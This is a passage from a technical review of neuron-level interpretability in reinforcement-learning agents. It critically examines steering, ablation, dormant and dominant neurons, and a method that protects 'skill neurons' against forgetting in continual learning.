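They argue that these experiments show causation and not just correlation. This seems right for the units they forced, but they do not report forcing random units or the second-best match for an attribute. They did vary the type of network. The assisted PPO agent reached its destination 90% of the time with six hidden layers instead of two, and 88% of the time with a different activation function.

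Random units would be an important comparison here. A car has few controls, and every unit in the last hidden layer connects directly to them, so forcing almost any of those units far enough in the right direction should change the throttle at least a little. It is more impressive that the car brakes and still stays in its lane. If only one unit in 50 could do that, the matching would have found an unusual unit, but if half of them could, picking a unit at random and trying a few values of c would have worked nearly as well.

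The researchers also tracked two motor primitives through training. The discrepancy between one unit and the car's speed fell as the success rate rose, especially between epochs 20 and 30. The discrepancy between another unit and the distance to the side fell along with the rate of driving off the road. They conclude that important primitives emerge during training. However, they chose these units because their discrepancies were small at the end of training, so one would expect larger discrepancies earlier even if the units had no part in the improvement.

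### Moving the goal, the plan or the arm

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2023) studied an image-processing agent that runs through mazes towards a piece of cheese. They found eleven channels in a middle layer that track where the cheese is. Raising the activation at a single other position, even in only one of these channels, could draw the agent there.

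The channels detect the cheese, and the agent changes its route in response to a false detection, as with the false reading described above. The control was only partial, and the researchers describe the goal as represented redundantly across several channels. The eleven channels therefore seem more like a set of imperfect copies than one focused neuron.

Other units reflect what an agent is about to do. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and needs to plan ahead, because pushing a box into a corner can leave the player stuck. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurrent agent in which particular channels stand for particular directions of movement. When such a channel is active at a square, this indicates that the plan includes moving in that direction from there. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free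 Reinforcement Learning* (Bush and colleagues, 2025) provides causal evidence for such plans. It uses linear probes to find directions in activation space that represent planned moves, and shows that adding those directions to the agent's activations changes its behaviour. These directions can involve many channels, so the result does not show that any single channel is enough to change behaviour.

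Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steered larger robot models in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They searched the feed-forward layers of OpenVLA and π0, a predecessor of π0.5, for neurons associated with words for speed and direction. Overriding these neurons' activations changed how the robot moved, in simulation and on a real arm. Because these models take written instructions, they may connect words with movements, which the drawer agent would not do. Even so, each label needs to be tested individually, since the π0.5 feature moved the arm the wrong way.

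### Removing parts of a control policy

In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) damaged three agents by setting blocks of neighbouring units to zero. One agent had to swing up a pole on a moving cart and then balance it, one had to swing up a pendulum without a cart, and one had to balance a pole that started upright on a cart. Each had an actor with 400 units in its first hidden layer and 300 in its second. The researchers varied the block size from 5% to 90% of a layer and moved the block along the layer in steps of ten units.

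| Task | Blocks in the first layer | Blocks in the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, swing-up | Return falls slowly as the block grows | Return falls sharply even for small blocks |
| Pendulum, swing-up | Return falls slowly as the block grows | Little effect up to a third of the layer |
| Cart and pole, balance only | Generally no effect up to half of the layer | Return falls sharply even for small blocks |

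Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up a pole and the second how to control a cart, because the agents that share each demand were sensitive in the same layer. This is possible, but three tasks are too few to support it. Whenever one task differs from the other two, those two form a pair, and two of the three possible pairs share an obvious demand (swinging up a pole or moving a cart). A better test would be to damage the first layer of a single agent that can do all three tasks and see whether this harms only the swing-up.

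The order of units in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so a block of neighbours is effectively a random set. The study therefore measures how much random damage a policy can take more than it measures the role of particular units. An agent can lose half of a layer with no drop in return on one task, but fail on another after losing 5% of a layer. Some removals raised the return, which the researchers attribute to units with competing roles. Because the effects vary this much, a matched random control has to come from the same layer and the same task.

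The smallest blocks contained 15 or 20 units, so the study cannot show what a single unit does, though the overlap between blocks could narrow this down a little. In the cart-and-pole swing-up, removing units 100 to 119 of the first layer made the agent fail. Each of those units also belongs to one of the neighbouring blocks, 90 to 109 or 110 to 129. If the agent did not fail when each neighbouring block was removed separately, the failure would require losing units from both 100 to 109 and 110 to 119, and no single unit would be responsible.

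Meyes and colleagues also computed how strongly each unit's activation correlated with the agent's action during an episode. In the cart-and-pole swing-up, the agents with the highest returns generally had correlations that varied little from unit to unit. In the pendulum task, by contrast, returns were higher when the correlations were strong and varied. The researchers infer that some tasks need specialised units while others need units with general roles. But the correlations in a damaged agent also depend on what it is doing. If it keeps swinging the pole from side to side without getting it upright, many of its units may correlate with its actions only because it repeats the same few movements.

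### Slots that researchers build in

A multi-agent study from September 2026 seems to offer much stronger evidence for single components. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, trained teams of agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent's network includes 16 "concept slots". A slot computes one vector for the presence of its concept, another for its absence, and a probability p, and it passes on

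p × (presence vector) + (1 − p) × (absence vector).

The researchers did not specify what each slot should represent. After training, they labelled eleven of the slots by measuring how strongly each one affected the network's reconstruction of different parts of the agent's observations. They then fixed p at 0 or 1 for one slot at a time and had the team play ten battles in each condition. Without intervention, the team won every battle.

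| Label of the slot | Win rate with p = 0 | Win rate with p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| The agent's own state | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Movement direction | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Enemy 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Enemy 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Previous action | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Enemy 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Enemy 5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Unit type | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Teammate 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Teammate 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

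Fixing p at 0 severely reduced the win rate for four of the eleven slots. For the others, ten battles are too few to say much. Suppose an intervention had no effect and the team lost 4 of 20 battles, ten played with the intervention and ten without. All four losses would fall among the ten battles with the intervention about 4% of the time. A win rate of 0.60 is therefore only moderate evidence of harm, particularly when several slots are tested, and 0.90 is hardly any evidence.

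The labels don't explain the differences very well. The five enemies are all of the same type, yet the agent lost every battle when the slot for enemy 3 was fixed at 0 and three in ten when the slot for enemy 5 was. The slots for enemies 1 and 3 probably carry information about more than the enemies they are named after. Only the label for enemy 1 has further support. In one battle, that slot's activation fell as the enemy moved away, recovered when it came near and dropped sharply when it died.

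Setting p to 0 also differs from an ordinary ablation because the slot still sends the vector that stands for absence. The rest of the network then gets false information instead of none, which may be more harmful. The researchers report interventions only on the eleven labelled slots, although the five unlabelled ones would have made a natural control.

Even with more battles and better controls, the result would be weak evidence about whether training produces focused neurons. The designers divided the network into 16 slots and made everything that determines an agent's choice of action pass through them, so some slots were bound to matter. They also trained the slots to preserve the agent's observations, and their labelling procedure had to assign a different slot to each of the eleven parts of the observation. In an ordinary hidden layer, no such rule stops a concept from spreading over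 hundreds of neurons, so finding it in one neuron would be evidence about what training does. Each slot also passes on a vector of 16 numbers, so it is not a single neuron.

### Dormant neurons

Whether removing a unit has any effect also depends on how active the unit is. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the share of inactive neurons grows while agents train. They score a neuron by

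s = (average size of its activation) ÷ (mean of these averages over all neurons in the layer),

and call it dormant if s is at or below a threshold τ. Suppose the average activations in a layer of four neurons are 3, 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. Their mean is 1, so the scores are the same four numbers, and with τ = 0.1 the last two neurons are dormant.

Neurons seem to go dormant mainly because an agent's training targets keep changing. Deep Q-networks, like critics, learn partly from their own earlier estimates, so their targets change throughout training. In an image classifier, the number of dormant neurons fell when the researchers trained it with fixed labels but rose when they shuffled the labels from time to time, with a jump at each shuffle. The number also rose in agents that learned from a fixed collection of recorded games, but not when the researchers fixed the targets too.

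Sokar and colleagues found that removing dormant neurons during training did not affect performance. They used τ = 0, so a neuron counted as dormant only if it was inactive on every input they checked. Removing a neuron that always outputs zero cannot change the network's output at that moment. More informatively, the agents didn't need these neurons later either, because neurons that became dormant mostly stayed dormant.

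With a higher threshold, a dormant neuron can still have a role. For example, a neuron in the drawer agent might have an activation of 5 when the gripper slips off the handle, which happens in 1% of time steps, and 0 otherwise. Its average activation would be 0.05, so if the layer's mean is 1, the neuron is dormant at τ = 0.1, although it may be essential for recovering from a slip. Removing it would do no harm in most episodes but could make the agent fail in the few where the gripper slips.

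Dormant neurons with important roles may be rare, or easy to replace. Sokar and colleagues' method, ReDo, regularly gives dormant neurons new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. It improved agents' performance, and a dormancy threshold of 0.1 worked better than 0 or 0.025. If many neurons below 0.1 had important roles, erasing them would probably do more harm than good.

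Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, argue that the dormancy score, which is based on activation size, works for simple networks but becomes less informative in more complex ones. They instead measure gradients, which training uses to adjust each neuron. *PRIME* (2026), a study of drones that provide emergency communications, also uses gradients to separate dormant neurons from "silent" ones, whose activation and gradient are both close to zero. A dormant neuron with a large gradient may be acquiring a role, so ablating it can give different results at different points in training.

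Dormant neurons also make random controls too easy to beat. If half of a layer is dormant, a random set of 20 neurons contains only about ten active ones. Removing any 20 active neurons would then probably do more damage than removing the control set, even if they were chosen at random. Matching the control neurons by activity avoids this problem. Dormancy might also explain why the agent could lose half of its first layer, though Meyes and colleagues did not measure dormancy.

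### Dominant neurons

In the opposite imbalance, called neuron dominance, a few neurons account for most of a layer's activity. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Understanding the Effects of Neuron Dominance in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Dominance complicates the dormancy score because one very active neuron raises the layer's mean. In the layer of four neurons, removing the first from the calculation lowers the mean to 0.33. The third neuron's score then rises from 0.08 to 0.24, so it no longer counts as dormant, although its activity hasn't changed.

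Ablating a dominant neuron can also have a large effect even if the neuron has no specific role. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and 99 of them have an average activation of 0.5. The last one stays between 49 and 51 whatever the agent is doing, so it accounts for about half of the layer's activity but carries almost no information about the state. The next layer has learned to rely on this nearly constant input. Setting the neuron to zero would shift every sum it feeds into, probably far outside the normal range, and the agent might fail at everything. The neuron could then look like the most important skill unit in the network. Replacing its activation with its average of 50 instead would probably leave the agent's behaviour almost unchanged.

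## Units whose activity tracks success at a task

Lan and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity correlates with an agent's progress towards its goal. They protected these neurons while the agent learned another task, then measured how well it could still do the first one. They did not remove the neurons or force them to be active.

### Keeping old tasks while learning new ones

An agent that learns to open a drawer and then to close it uses the same weights for both tasks, so the updates that improve closing can undo what it learned about opening. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) distinguishes this catastrophic forgetting from the opposite failure, loss of plasticity, in which earlier learning leaves an agent less and less able to learn anything new. Freezing every weight would prevent forgetting but also stop all learning. Researchers call the need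 to avoid both failures the stability-plasticity dilemma. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a third requirement, scalability, because an agent could avoid the dilemma by using a new network for every task, but it would need more memory each time.

A compromise is to slow learning only in the neurons that matter for old tasks. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by Neuron-Level Plasticity Control*, Paik, Oh and colleagues estimate each neuron's importance and give important neurons a lower learning rate. *Neuro-evolutionary Continual Reinforcement Learning* uses a stricter method that stores the set of neurons active for a task and freezes them. Lan and colleagues' contribution is a new way to choose the neurons.

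### Agreement with progress

At every time step t, they record each neuron's activation a(N, t) and a measure q(t) of how close the agent is to its goal. They average both over many steps, then count how often the two are on the same side of their averages:

Acc(N) = share of steps at which "a(N, t) is above its mean" and "q(t) is above its mean" are both true or both false

Score(N) = the larger of Acc(N) and 1 − Acc(N)

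Suppose q is how far the drawer is open, from 0 to 1, and we have ten steps. The neuron's mean activation is 0.8 and the mean of q is 0.48.

| Step | Activation | Above 0.8? | Drawer open | Above 0.48? | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | No | 0 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0.1 | No | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.4 | No | 0 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.3 | No | 0.1 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 1.2 | Yes | 0.3 | No | No |
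| 6 | 0.5 | No | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| 7 | 1.4 | Yes | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 1.6 | Yes | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | 0.6 | No | 1 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 1.7 | Yes | 1 | Yes | Yes |

They agree at seven of the ten steps, so Acc and the score are both 0.7. A neuron with the opposite pattern, low whenever this one is high, would have an Acc of 0.3 but the same score of 0.7. No neuron can score below 0.5.

This calculation is nearly the same as the one Wang and colleagues use for the predictivity of skill neurons, with progress in place of the correct label. It doesn't account for how far each value is from its mean, so step 6, with the drawer barely past halfway, counts as much as step 10. It also doesn't account for the order of events, so a neuron that causes the drawer to open and a neuron that responds to the result can get the same score.

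In this example, a neuron that merely passed on the handle's position would score a perfect 1, because q is calculated from that position. A network might contain such a neuron before any training.

### Slowing down the selected neurons

After the agent has learned a task, Lan and colleagues rank the neurons by score and select the top 20%. While the agent learns the next task, they multiply the updates to each selected neuron by

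mask = 0.2 × (1 − score),

and leave the updates to all other neurons unchanged.

| Score | Mask | Updates become |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 times smaller |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | about 17 times smaller |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 50 times smaller |
| 1 | 0 | zero |

Even the lowest possible score cuts a selected neuron's updates to a tenth of their usual size. Whether a neuron is selected therefore matters much more than its exact score, and the method nearly divides the network into trainable and mostly frozen neurons.

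The tenfold figure depends on when the mask is applied. Lan and colleagues' pseudocode multiplies the gradient by the mask in an ordinary gradient-descent step, but their settings list Adam as the optimiser. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by an estimate of the gradient's usual size. If a gradient is always 2, the result is 2/2 = 1. If a mask shrinks the gradient to 0.2 before Adam's division, the result is 0.2/0.2, which is also 1. *Adam* (2014), which introduced the optimiser, presents this insensitivity to gradient scale as an advantage. *Unit Scaling* (2023) states that it holds exactly if the factor multiplying each weight's gradient is positive and constant throughout training, and a small stabilising term in Adam's formula is set to zero.

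Lan and colleagues' masks change only between tasks, and training on one task could last for two million updates. If they applied a mask before Adam's division, it would shrink the updates only until the running averages adjusted, which takes a few thousand updates with Adam's usual settings. The mask must therefore act on the final update to give lasting protection. It probably did, since agents with only the mask forgot less than unprotected ones.

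Slowing updates to a neuron's own weights also doesn't fully preserve what it does. If the selected neurons are spread evenly over the layers, a neuron in the second hidden layer receives about 614 of its 768 inputs from unselected neurons, which remain free to change. Its activation in the same state can therefore drift even if its own weights don't change.

Replaying old experience can correct some of this drift. Lan and colleagues keep 100,000 steps from earlier training, or 200 episodes of 500 steps. Every tenth update uses a batch of these steps instead of new ones. The stored steps include their original rewards, so the critic continues to learn which actions used to lead to reward.

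### How well the agents remembered

In the main experiments, simulated robot arms trained with soft actor-critic learned pairs of Meta-World tasks. Each agent went through its pair twice, for example opening a window, closing it, then opening and closing it again. Lan and colleagues ran every experiment with three random seeds. After each stage, they averaged the agent's success rates on the tasks it had met so far, then averaged these results across stages.

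This average doesn't start from zero. An agent that masters every new task and completely forgets the other one would succeed at its only task after the first stage and at one task out of two after each later stage. Its average would be

(1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.625.

The table gives the average success rate, followed in brackets by the measure of forgetting, where 1 is a complete loss.

| Training | Window: open, close | Drawer: open, close | Press button, open window |
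|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.63 (0.91) | 0.67 (0.78) | 0.62 (0.99) |
| Mask only | 0.78 (0.54) | 0.74 (0.64) | 0.71 (0.73) |
| Replay only | 0.81 (0.41) | 0.78 (0.48) | 0.70 (0.50) |
| Replay and mask on random neurons | 0.78 (0.42) | 0.72 (0.41) | 0.72 (0.70) |
| Replay and mask on chosen neurons | 0.90 (0.18) | 0.96 (0.07) | 0.95 (0.08) |

The unprotected agents score close to 0.625, so they forgot nearly everything. They had little trouble learning the tasks in these short sequences. For every pair, their average success rate on a task right after training on it was at least 0.94.

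The comparison with random neurons is the best evidence in the paper. Protecting random neurons added almost nothing to replay, and in the drawer pair the average was slightly lower than with replay alone. Protecting the neurons with the highest scores added 0.09 to 0.25. The comparison is also fair in that random neurons with low scores would still receive strong protection under the same formula, because the mask is at most 0.1 for any selected neuron.

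With three seeds, the size of the difference is uncertain. For the drawer pair, the result with random neurons is 0.72 ± 0.26, which two runs at 0.87 and one at 0.42 would produce. Success on tasks the agent had just learned also varied widely in this condition, at 0.83 ± 0.23, so at least one agent may never have learned one of its tasks. The difference is clearest for the button and window pair, at 0.95 ± 0.05 with the chosen neurons and 0.72 ± 0.01 with random ones. The chosen neurons did better in all three pairs, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

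However, the random neurons were not matched for activity, so some may have been dormant. Ranking neurons by average activation alone would be a useful second control. If neurons chosen this way preserved old tasks equally well, agreement with progress would not explain the original selection's advantage over random neurons.

### More tasks, Atari games and other methods

Two longer sequences had four tasks each, and the agents again went through them twice. Lan and colleagues' method had average success rates of 0.66 and 0.74, clearly better than the highest rates among the seven other methods they tested, which were 0.48 and 0.44. But forgetting rose to 0.48 and 0.34, so an agent that learned each task in turn would already have lost a good deal of that skill by the end of the first round.

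Longer sequences of tasks could also use up the free neurons. Suppose the masks accumulate and each task selects 20% of the network independently of the others. After four tasks, 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the neurons would be protected, and after ten tasks 89%. If related tasks select many of the same neurons, the protected share would grow more slowly. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to set the number of selected neurons by hand for tasks of different complexity.

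The Atari results are harder to interpret. Lan and colleagues rescale each game's return so that random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. On the pair Pong and Bowling, their method averaged 0.87 with forgetting of 0.05, while the next best method averaged 0.66. On BankHeist and Alien, their method averaged 0.57 and the next best 0.48, but their method's forgetting was still 0.65.

In Pong, an agent can score well above 1 on this scale. The random score is −20.7 and the human score 9.3, so a perfect 21 becomes

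(21 + 20.7) / (9.3 + 20.7) = 1.39.

The average score on games just after training was 0.72. An agent that played Pong perfectly and Bowling at random would average about 0.70 over the two games. The method may have preserved Pong very well, but this score is weak evidence about whether the agent learned much Bowling.

Some of the other methods also scored suspiciously low. Paik and colleagues' method, which they had tested on classification, reached average success rates of 0.25 to 0.35 on the three Meta-World pairs, mainly because the agents hardly learned new tasks. CoTASP, a method designed for sequences of reinforcement-learning tasks, reached 0.03 to 0.07. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which slows changes to important weights rather than neurons, reached 0.63 to 0.68, about what complete forgetting would give.

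*Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Wołczyk, Zajac and colleagues, 2022) reported much better results with EWC, also using soft actor-critic and Meta-World tasks. On a sequence of 20 tasks, some of them repeated, EWC reached an average of 0.60, compared with 0.05 for training without protection. PackNet, which gives each task its own part of the network, reached 0.80. These agents had separate output layers for different tasks, which makes it easier to keep the tasks apart, so the numbers are not directly comparable with those of Lan and colleagues. They are still some evidence that EWC could have done better in Lan and colleagues' experiments, which did not include PackNet.

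This makes the claim that the method beats existing ones less convincing. It doesn't affect the comparison between chosen and random neurons, because both use the same training procedure.

### Scores without information

A high score can also come from how often the agent succeeds. Suppose that success is the measure of progress and holds at 90% of the recorded steps. A neuron that is above its mean at 90% of the steps, regardless of what the agent is doing, agrees with success at

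0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the steps.

Its score is 0.82 although it carries no information about success. A neuron that always outputs zero scores even higher, at 0.90. Its activity is never above its mean, so it matches success only at the 10% of steps where the agent is not succeeding, and the score is 1 − 0.1.

An informative neuron can rank below both. The last column of the table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the neuron's accuracy on success steps and its accuracy on all other steps, after reversing its predictions if necessary. An uninformative neuron scores 0.5.

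| Neuron | Above its mean during success | Above its mean otherwise | Score | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated to success | 90% | 90% | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Above its mean only during success | 75% | 0% | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The problem disappears if progress is above its mean at half of the steps, because both uninformative neurons then score 0.5. How serious it was depends on the mix of success and failure in the recorded steps. A high share of success is plausible, since Lan and colleagues let training on a task finish once the success rate was stable at 0.9 and selected the neurons afterwards. Plain accuracy was also one of the scores that failed Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity checks, for much the same reason.

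Protecting the top 20% of neurons worked better than protecting random ones, which should not have happened if the top 20% were mostly dead or unrelated neurons. The ranking must therefore have found many useful neurons despite this weakness, and correcting for the success rate might improve it.

### The same end state

Even a neuron that truly predicts success may only detect the end state, such as the open drawer.

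Two of the three task pairs make this especially likely because their tasks are opposites. A neuron that detects an open drawer has high activity when the agent has succeeded at opening it and low activity when the agent has succeeded at closing it. The score ignores whether activity rises or falls with success, so the neuron could rank near the top for both tasks. Protecting it would make sense, since any policy for either task needs information about the drawer's position. But the neuron would encode that position rather than either of the two different skills, opening and closing.

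The third pair is a better test because pressing a button and opening a window involve different objects. It also has the clearest advantage over random neurons, so detectors for a shared object can't explain the whole effect. The neurons could still detect things useful for one task at a time, such as whether the button is down.

Comparing steps with the same handle position would remove some of this ambiguity. For example, one could take all steps at which the drawer is half open and test whether a neuron's activation predicts that the drawer will soon be fully open. A neuron that only encodes the handle's position could no longer score well, but one that tracks a firm grip might. The test would therefore narrow down the possible explanations without settling whether the neuron causes success.

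### Protecting a network that doesn't act

Soft actor-critic trains an actor alongside critics. Lan and colleagues' version has two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. Their method selects neurons separately in each network. To find out whether the actor's or the critics' selected neurons mattered more, they applied the method to the actor alone and to the critics alone. The table again gives average success, with forgetting in brackets.

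| Task pair | Actor only | Critics only | All networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window: open, close | 0.76 (0.58) | 0.79 (0.48) | 0.90 (0.18) |
| Drawer: open, close | 0.79 (0.55) | 0.86 (0.31) | 0.96 (0.07) |
| Press button, open window | 0.81 (0.45) | 0.85 (0.35) | 0.95 (0.08) |

Protecting the critics helped slightly more in every pair, though the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. This fits poorly with the claim that the selected neurons encode skills, because the critics don't control the arm.

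Lan and colleagues have a sensible explanation. The actor learns from the critics' estimates, so if the critics adapt to the new task, even a protected actor shifts towards behaviour that suits it. Protecting the critics slows their change, and therefore the actor's too. On this account, the critics' neurons help to maintain the actor's skill by preserving estimates of which actions are good.

Earlier studies reached the opposite practical conclusion. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) protects only the actor, on the grounds that forgetting in the critic does not directly affect behaviour. Wołczyk and colleagues tested this choice by adding increasing amounts of protection to the critic in three methods. Performance stayed about the same at first, then fell. With a method that trains the network to reproduce its old outputs, average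 success fell from 0.82 without critic protection to 0.77 with a moderate amount, and fell further with more.

The critic still helped with learning new tasks. When Wołczyk and colleagues carried over only one network from one task to the next, the average benefit on their scale was 0.20 for the critic and 0.06 for the actor. A critic may help most when it keeps what it learned on earlier tasks as a starting point but can still change.

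The order of tasks might explain part of the disagreement. *Continual World* (2021), which introduced the benchmark Wołczyk and colleagues used, notes that forgetting in the critic is most obviously a problem when a task comes back, because the critic has to relearn it from scratch. In Lan and colleagues' experiments, every task comes back. Their mask also works differently, since it slows changes to selected neurons rather than pulling the critic's outputs towards their old values.

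How well replay works may also depend on the length of the sequence. Lan and colleagues train both actor and critics on stored experience, and with two tasks, replay alone raised average success to between 0.70 and 0.81. A similar procedure that Wołczyk and colleagues tried, which kept all past experience, reached only 0.09 on the sequence of 20 tasks, barely better than no protection. So combining replay with masks might not work nearly as well on sequences much longer than those Lan and colleagues tried.

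### From protection to skill

Lan and colleagues show more than a correlation. They intervened on what the agents could change during training, and the choice of neurons affected what the agents remembered. When a protected agent returned to a task in the second round, it often succeeded before any retraining. That result matters most to someone who wants an agent to keep its abilities, and "skill neuron" is a convenient name for a neuron that helps the agent do so.

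The experiment is evidence that the selected neurons are worth protecting, but it does not show that they encode skills in a stronger sense, because a neuron that only detects the handle would also be worth protecting.

Twenty percent of the 2,304 hidden neurons in each network is about 460. Lan and colleagues tried different proportions on the button and window pair, and average success rose as they selected more neurons, then fell after a certain point. They think success rose because the selection included more neurons that encode the skill, and fell because it began to include neurons that don't. If this is right, the knowledge is spread over hundreds of neurons. If a single neuron were mostly responsible for opening drawers, a much smaller selection would have included it, and adding 400 others should have made little difference.

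The curve also has a simpler explanation. Protecting more neurons preserves more of the agent's performance on the old task but leaves fewer neurons to learn the new one. Any reasonable ranking of neurons by importance would probably work best with an intermediate proportion protected, whether or not the neurons encoded skills.

Lan and colleagues adopted the terms "focused neurons" and "group neurons" but did not test which term describes the neurons they selected. The score could not show this, because it is computed for one neuron at a time and for only one concept, progress.

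An agent might also retain tasks without any special neurons. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) reports that evolution strategies, which improve a network by trying random variations of its weights, most consistently achieved a good balance between retaining old tasks and learning new ones. This balance was better when more of the networks with nearly the same weights could solve both the old and new tasks. That is a property of the whole network and doesn't depend on identifying neurons to protect.

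Lan and colleagues did not remove the selected neurons from a trained agent or force them to be active. They suggest, as future work, pruning the less relevant neurons and adjusting the selected ones to control behaviour. A first test, which would need no further training, would hold the actor's 460 selected neurons at their average values and compare the drop in success with the drop from holding 460 other neurons with similar activity from the same layers. If holding the selected neurons reduces success more at opening the drawer but not at the agent's other tasks, the skill depends at least partly on them.
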